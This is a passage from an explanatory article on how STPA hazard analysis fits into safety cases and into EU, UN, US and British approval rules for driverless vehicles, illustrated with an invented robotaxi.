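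The design error has no failure rate of its own, but snow has a frequency, and weather records and winter tests can supply the first two fractions. The estimate would still be wrong if the fractions depended on each other, for example if more people take the bus when it snows. But it is accurate enough to show that the company should not run the vehicle in snow until it has fixed the problem.

Unknown scenarios are harder to assess because there is no figure to look up, but road records can give a rough idea of how often new causes of danger will appear. If a test fleet logs 200 dangerous events and 12 causes occur only once, the standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will have a new cause is about 12 in 200, or 6%. This assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions with the same software, so a move to a new city or a major update would undermine the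 estimate. It also doesn't show how serious the next event with a new cause will be.

Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against numbers that engineers assign to software before it has been on the road, and much weaker against rates measured in tests and in service. A release decision does need an estimate of residual risk, but those who want one should not expect to get it from an STPA, or from an FMEA or a HARA attached to it.

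### Where an STPA belongs in a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its principal author. Developers must write a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists many topics that the safety case must address, but it sets no maximum crash rate and lets developers choose their hazard-analysis methods.

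For the invented taxi, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe to pull away from the kerb within its operational design domain. The argument beneath it needs several smaller claims:

| Claim | What STPA contributes | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The team searched thoroughly for hazards | The analysis, documented as J3307 requires | A second team's analysis; incident records |
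| Every scenario found has an adequate remedy | Links from each scenario to a requirement | Reviews of whether the remedy would work |
| The taxi meets its requirements | Tests worth running, such as the parked van | Test results; analysis of the software's logic |
| Hardware faults are rare enough | Which faults would matter most | FMEA, FTA and failure rates |
| The perception software recognises hidden areas | The reason this matters | Measured error rates on representative streets |
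| The remaining risk is acceptable | Scenarios to simulate and monitor | Crash and near-miss data; a stated limit on risk |

STPA contributes most to the first two claims and least to the last. The fifth relies much more on testing. If the taxi passes the parked-van test 59 times without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time under those test conditions. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 passes without a failure. The STPA gives the company a reason to test with parked vans, but it doesn't determine how many passes are enough.

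The last claim also depends on a limit on risk, which somebody has to choose and defend because no analysis can supply it. A company might aim for its vehicles to cause fewer injuries than human drivers do on the same streets, or set a stricter limit for children.

An assessor should be most suspicious of the step from "we carried out an STPA" to "we found the hazards". J3307 makes it easy to check that the work was done, but the work supports the second claim only as far as analyses of this kind usually find the hazards that exist. A company can strengthen this step by checking its STPA against later incidents. If the analysis already included 34 of 40 dangerous scenarios discovered since, the assessor can consider a measured success rate of 85% and ask about the six it missed.

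## How regulators treat the analysis when they approve automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* lists STPA as a method that manufacturers may use when they apply for European Union approval of a driverless vehicle. It does not require them to use STPA or define what a good one contains. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that drive a set route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. The invented taxi would fall into the first group.

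### What the European rule requires

Every manufacturer must have an analysis that shows how its ADS will avoid or mitigate hazards. Under point 3.5.5 of Annex III, Part 2, the approval authority checks for a hazard analysis and risk assessment of the overall concept, and for a safety approach to the ADS itself that works in both directions between possible hazards and the design. This approach "may be based on" FMEA, FTA and STPA, or on any similar process. The authority also inspects the plans and results of the manufacturer's validation tests.

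The word "may" makes each method optional, but it appears that the analysis must still work in both directions, from hazards and from the design. A manufacturer that relied only on STPA, which starts from losses and hazards, might therefore have to explain which part of its work starts from the design.

UN Regulation 157 separately covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stays available. Its annex on safety assessment gives manufacturers the same choice of methods.

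The EU rule is more specific about what the analysis must cover:

- interactions with other vehicle systems, such as the brakes
- failures of the ADS and its reactions to them
- situations in which the ADS misunderstands its surroundings or controls the vehicle inadequately
- how the manufacturer identified and selected scenarios
- how the ADS makes decisions, including in emergencies and under national traffic rules
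- foreseeable misuse, mistakes by operators or passengers, and tampering
- threats to cybersecurity
- operational problems, such as a lost connection, poor maintenance or trouble with the remote operator

All three of the taxi's loss scenarios fit this list. The hidden child is a case of misunderstood surroundings, the delayed video is a connection problem, and "disregard obstacle" is an operator's mistake. A manufacturer could find them without STPA, but an FMEA that covers only broken parts would miss much of the list.

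The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left point 3.5.5 unchanged. Manufacturers already had to make sure that their suppliers managed safety properly. One of the amendments extends this duty to any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the ADS.

### What a spot check can find

The manufacturer normally keeps the hazard analysis, as part of a set of confidential material. Officials can inspect this material, for example at the company's engineering offices, both during approval and afterwards. The authority keeps a separate, formal package of documents for at least 10 years after production ends.

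Regulators assess the hazard analysis by spot checks. They have to establish that the argument for safety is understandable and logical, that the functions of the automated driving system implement it, and that the validation plans are robust enough.

Suppose an STPA contains 1,000 loss scenarios, the remedies for 20 of them don't work, and an assessor examines 30 scenarios chosen at random. The chance that the assessor examines at least one of the 20 is about 46%. Assessors can improve on this by concentrating on the scenarios that could kill someone, but they cannot pick a scenario that the team never wrote down.

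*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that could help. This voluntary guidance for manufacturers and authorities, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that an assessor can start from known risks and check how the design deals with them, or start from the system's functions and ask which dangerous conditions it can cope with. An assessor who started from the taxi's pull-away function, without looking at the company's context table, might think of a coat caught in the door.

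The authority also has to run or witness tests. Testers simulate a fault in an individual unit by feeding in false signals, much as the researchers did with the RAVEN surgical robot. They also test difficult situations, such as an object that is hard to detect, a lost connection or an absent remote operator. The results must agree with the documented summary of the hazard analysis.

An STPA can make these tests much more useful. A tester told to use an object that is hard to detect might well choose a pedestrian in dark clothing, standing in full view of the cameras. The taxi could pass that test and still pull away past a van that hides a child. A tester who had read the first loss scenario would know to include the van in the test.

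### Safer overall and in each scenario

The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a human-driven vehicle doing comparable work in comparable situations. The manufacturer must show that the ADS does not increase risk either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

A fleet can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. Suppose that human-driven taxis in a city injure 100 people a year, 5 of them in encounters with emergency vehicles, while a driverless fleet doing the same work injures 50, 10 of them in such encounters. The driverless fleet halves the overall risk but doubles the risk around emergency vehicles, so it meets the overall condition and fails the other. That failure will be noticed only if somebody has included encounters with emergency vehicles in the list of scenarios. STPA can help add scenarios to that list, but it cannot supply the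 injury figures.

The regulation suggests a figure for the overall risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example. A manufacturer may choose another measure if it can justify the choice, and the researchers suggest comparing a robotaxi with ordinary taxis.

Nobody could confirm the suggested figure by driving before approval, because a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Since 2022, the EU has let driverless vehicles onto the market through a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. If 1,500 taxis each ran for 12 hours a day, they would need more than four and a half years to drive that many hours. The manufacturer therefore has to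 argue from simulations, track tests and less serious events, and the scenarios it includes limit how strong that argument can be.

### A fixed list of tests for parking

For self-parking cars, the March 2026 amendment removes the limit of 1,500 and adds a list of test scenarios. Such a list is practical because traffic in car parks is slow and fairly predictable. In one test, an object stands close to the car before it sets off. In another, which is essentially the taxi's parked-van test, something crosses the car's path, sometimes from behind an obstruction.

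An STPA would probably expose a weakness in the list. Several tests use the "smallest relevant object", which means the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to, as specified by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer specifies a child 80 centimetres tall, a successful test with a dummy of that height does not show what the car will do when a baby is crawling or somebody is lying in front of it. An analyst who starts from the hazard "the car comes too close to a person" has to consider these people whether or not the sensors can detect them.

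The approval authority can deal with this because it sets the criteria for passing and can ask for more scenarios. But two authorities could set different criteria for similar cars, and an approval from one EU country is valid in all the others.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for two texts on automated driving. Their content is similar, but they belong to different treaties and have different legal effects:

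| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How it takes effect | Authorities approve vehicles, and other countries recognise the approvals | Each country decides how to put it into national law |
| Status in autumn 2026 | Still a draft, open to objections | Established, but not binding on manufacturers until a country adopts it |

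Regulation 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026, which opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the members object by the end of January 2027, and it will enter into force on the day of its adoption. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound by it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected entry into force as about a month after the June vote, but the official notice sets a longer timetable for Regulation 185.

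Under the new framework, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case. It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. Once the vehicles are in service, it must monitor them and report on their performance. The UN body responsible for the rules says that the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human.

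The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This should make the hazard analysis more important than it would be under a fixed driving test, because the manufacturer has to justify its choice of test scenarios in the safety case.

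The published summaries of both texts and of their draft guidance do not name a hazard analysis method. The full texts may mention STPA, but a manufacturer should not assume that it has the same status under the UN rules as under the EU regulation.

The guidance is meant to explain the rules and give examples "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It covers the structure of a safety case, tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims, and thresholds for reporting incidents. The forum is not expected to vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore take effect before the guidance on how to judge a safety case is final.

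### Control constraints written into law

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, have already proposed changes to the UN texts on handing control back to a person, in several papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The ADS would have to keep the vehicle under control until the handover is complete. If the person is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out, it would have to cancel the handover and bring the vehicle to a stable stop. Contact with the steering wheel would no longer count as a sign of readiness. The person would instead have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover.

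In STPA's terms, these proposals forbid the unsafe control action "the ADS gives up control while nobody else has taken it". That is the hazard STPA added to the HAZOP results in NHTSA's study of lane centring. The proposal on steering wheels deals with the poor feedback that kept Autopilot running in the Florida crash.

Once regulators know about a hazard of this kind, they can write the constraint into the rules, and manufacturers then have to meet it whatever method they use. This works well for handovers, which nearly every partly automated vehicle has, but less well for hazards that depend on one company's design, such as an empty object list. Rulemaking is also slow. The drafting group has until January 2029 to submit its final amendments in this phase.

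### The United States and Great Britain

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no official has to review a hazard analysis before a driverless car goes on sale. The federal standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and none sets a performance level for the driving software.

NHTSA had proposed a partial alternative called AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have submitted information about their safety processes, including independent assessments. The agency announced the proposal on 20 December 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the Federal Register published it the following month, so sources differ on its date. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026.

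In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for its robotaxis, which have no human controls and so cannot meet standards written for vehicles that do. An exemption from an equipment standard allows a vehicle to lack that equipment but doesn't certify that the company found the hazards in its driving software.

The agency is preparing new voluntary guidance. It asked for comments on 31 July 2026 and will accept them for a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and dealings with emergency services. Another would cover "behavioral competencies", which are specific things a vehicle must be able to do, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

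Tests of such competencies would give the public a minimum standard that is easy to understand, but they tend to examine one behaviour at a time. The taxi might pass one test for making way for ambulances and another for stopping when a person is in its path. Neither would show what it does when an ambulance is behind it and a child is in front, the conflict found in its context table. An STPA would be a good source of tests that combine competencies.

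The United States must also decide what to do with Global Technical Regulation 26. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 Agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't. The agency asked whether the draft conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. Its other work that year leaned towards fewer rules. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, describes its January request for comments on "vestigial" safety standards, which may no longer serve much purpose but still impose costs.

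Incident reports are one of NHTSA's main sources of information about automated vehicles. The agency is seeking to renew its reporting requirements for three years in a reduced form, which it says will ease the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety. The reports can alert NHTSA to a hazard, but without the company's hazard analysis, the agency cannot tell whether engineers missed the hazard or knew about it and chose a poor remedy.

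Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself. The Act's safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the Act does not prescribe a method of hazard analysis. It may help accident analysis more, because it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without assigning blame. These inspectors would have the access and purpose that a CAST needs.

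### Gaps between the analysis and the approval

No approval rule described here requires STPA or any other named method. The EU regulation makes its list of methods optional, and the guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues is voluntary and cannot add requirements. An authority would need a legal basis to require SAE J3307, the STPA standard. Two vehicles could therefore be approved after very different hazard analyses.

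There is also no agreed way to tell whether a search was complete. The EU regulation requires "reasonable coverage" of scenarios but gives no measure of it. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest describing driving situations in layers, listing the possible elements of each layer, and combining them to generate scenarios. This is a much larger version of the taxi's context table, and it too covers only the elements that somebody lists. Ciuffo and colleagues recognise that the lists would need to be as exhaustive as possible.

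The EU rule treats the analysis as confidential, so hardly anyone outside the company and the authority can see it. Companies have good reasons to protect designs that competitors could copy or attackers could exploit, but the secrecy also prevents researchers from checking approved analyses against later accidents. A company could disclose a good deal without revealing its design, for example by publishing its list of hazards and stating how many serious incidents matched a scenario already in its analysis.

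The EU regulation defines assessors' competence mainly through ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and assessors can demonstrate it with qualifications or training. An assessor could apparently qualify without ever having carried out an STPA, though the regulation doesn't address this. Such an assessor might check every ASIL correctly but not notice that the control structure leaves out the remote assistant.

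Under Regulation 185, other countries will depend on that person's judgement. When Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, the United Kingdom's representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. This avoids repeating the same work in every country, but a weak assessment by one authority can allow a vehicle onto the roads in many countries.

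The regulations also tie the tests only loosely to the analysis. A paper from the United Kingdom finds that Regulation 185 has some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. The EU regulation requires the tests to agree with a summary of the hazard analysis, but its provisions on testing don't require a test for each loss scenario or a reason for leaving one out. A good authority would probably use its inspection to ask for both.

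The connection is weaker still once vehicles are in service. EU manufacturers must notify the authorities of serious crashes without delay and report problems that need a remedy within a month. Each year they must also show that the vehicles perform consistently with what the authority assessed before launch. The reporting provisions do not appear to require manufacturers to say whether their hazard analysis had included the scenario behind a crash or problem. An authority that never asks for this information cannot learn which manufacturers' analyses are reliable.

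The European Commission is studying indicators that could warn of danger before a crash. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. These indicators can help detect a vehicle that follows others too closely, but they would probably miss one that drives into an empty lane closed for roadworks, because nothing is in front of it. Engineers could use loss scenarios to design further indicators. For the taxi, one such indicator might be how often the remote assistant approves a departure based on old video.

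### When the supplier or the software is hard to inspect

The United Kingdom and its approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, have begun to consider whether a supplier could get an ADS approved separately from the vehicle. An authority would then assess the system once, even if several carmakers installed it. In their paper, they warn that the requirements would be hard to split, that companies might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

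Volvo's researchers found similar difficulties when carmakers and suppliers share an STPA. An approval for the taxi's perception software alone might not cover how the driving software responds to an empty object list. The paper proposes validating the system in actual vehicles, which would help if the tests include the messages between the two companies' products.

Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end driving systems, which use trained networks, need their own requirements. Its paper mentions that it is difficult to see how such a system reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour, or find the root cause of an accident. Yet Ciuffo and colleagues expect a manufacturer to identify the root cause of a reportable problem within a month under the EU's reporting rules. A company that cannot explain why its network failed to brake may still be able to show which constraint the network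 violated and add a separate check to enforce it. An authority would have to decide whether that explanation is sufficient.

The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage AI, including their data, training, validation and model changes, instead of testing each product in a new way. This approach resembles the extended control structure in UniSTPA, which also treats the people who choose training data as controllers. Auditing companies would avoid a new approval for every model update. But an audit can only confirm that somebody was responsible for including examples of children behind parked vans in the training data. A test is still needed to show whether the network stops for such a child.

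### Why the choice of method is still open

The evidence for making STPA compulsory is weak, although a regulator could close the most obvious gap by doing so. When independent analysts applied STPA and FMEA to the same braking system, each method revealed hazards that the other missed. Requiring STPA alone might lead some companies to spend less on a method that suits their product better, and requiring every method would add a lot of paperwork for an unknown benefit.

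Making a method compulsory also encourages teams to produce documents only to satisfy an assessor. Such a team can fill in the four types of unsafe control action for every command, copy the same vague constraint into each row, and produce what looks like a complete STPA. A team that has to defend its own choice of method has more reason to think about what that method might miss.

One practical argument against prescribing a method of analysis in law is that the method could be out of date before anyone managed to change it. The UN texts took about a decade to agree, and their next amendments may not be final until 2029. Meanwhile, engineers are still working out how to analyse a network that drives from camera images alone. A prescribed method would also give manufacturers an excuse after a crash, because they could say they had analysed the vehicle exactly as the law required.

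The main objection to letting companies choose their method is that they can pick the one that finds the fewest problems. The EU's list of subjects reduces this risk because manufacturers must cover remote operators, misuse and misunderstood surroundings whichever method they use. Regulators could extend that approach without prescribing STPA. They could require a diagram showing everyone who can command the vehicle, including police officers and road crews, and what information each receives. They could also ask for a reason whenever a dangerous scenario has no test. Finally, they could require manufacturers to report whether their analysis had included each serious incident, which would make a method that keeps missing hazards harder to defend at the next approval.
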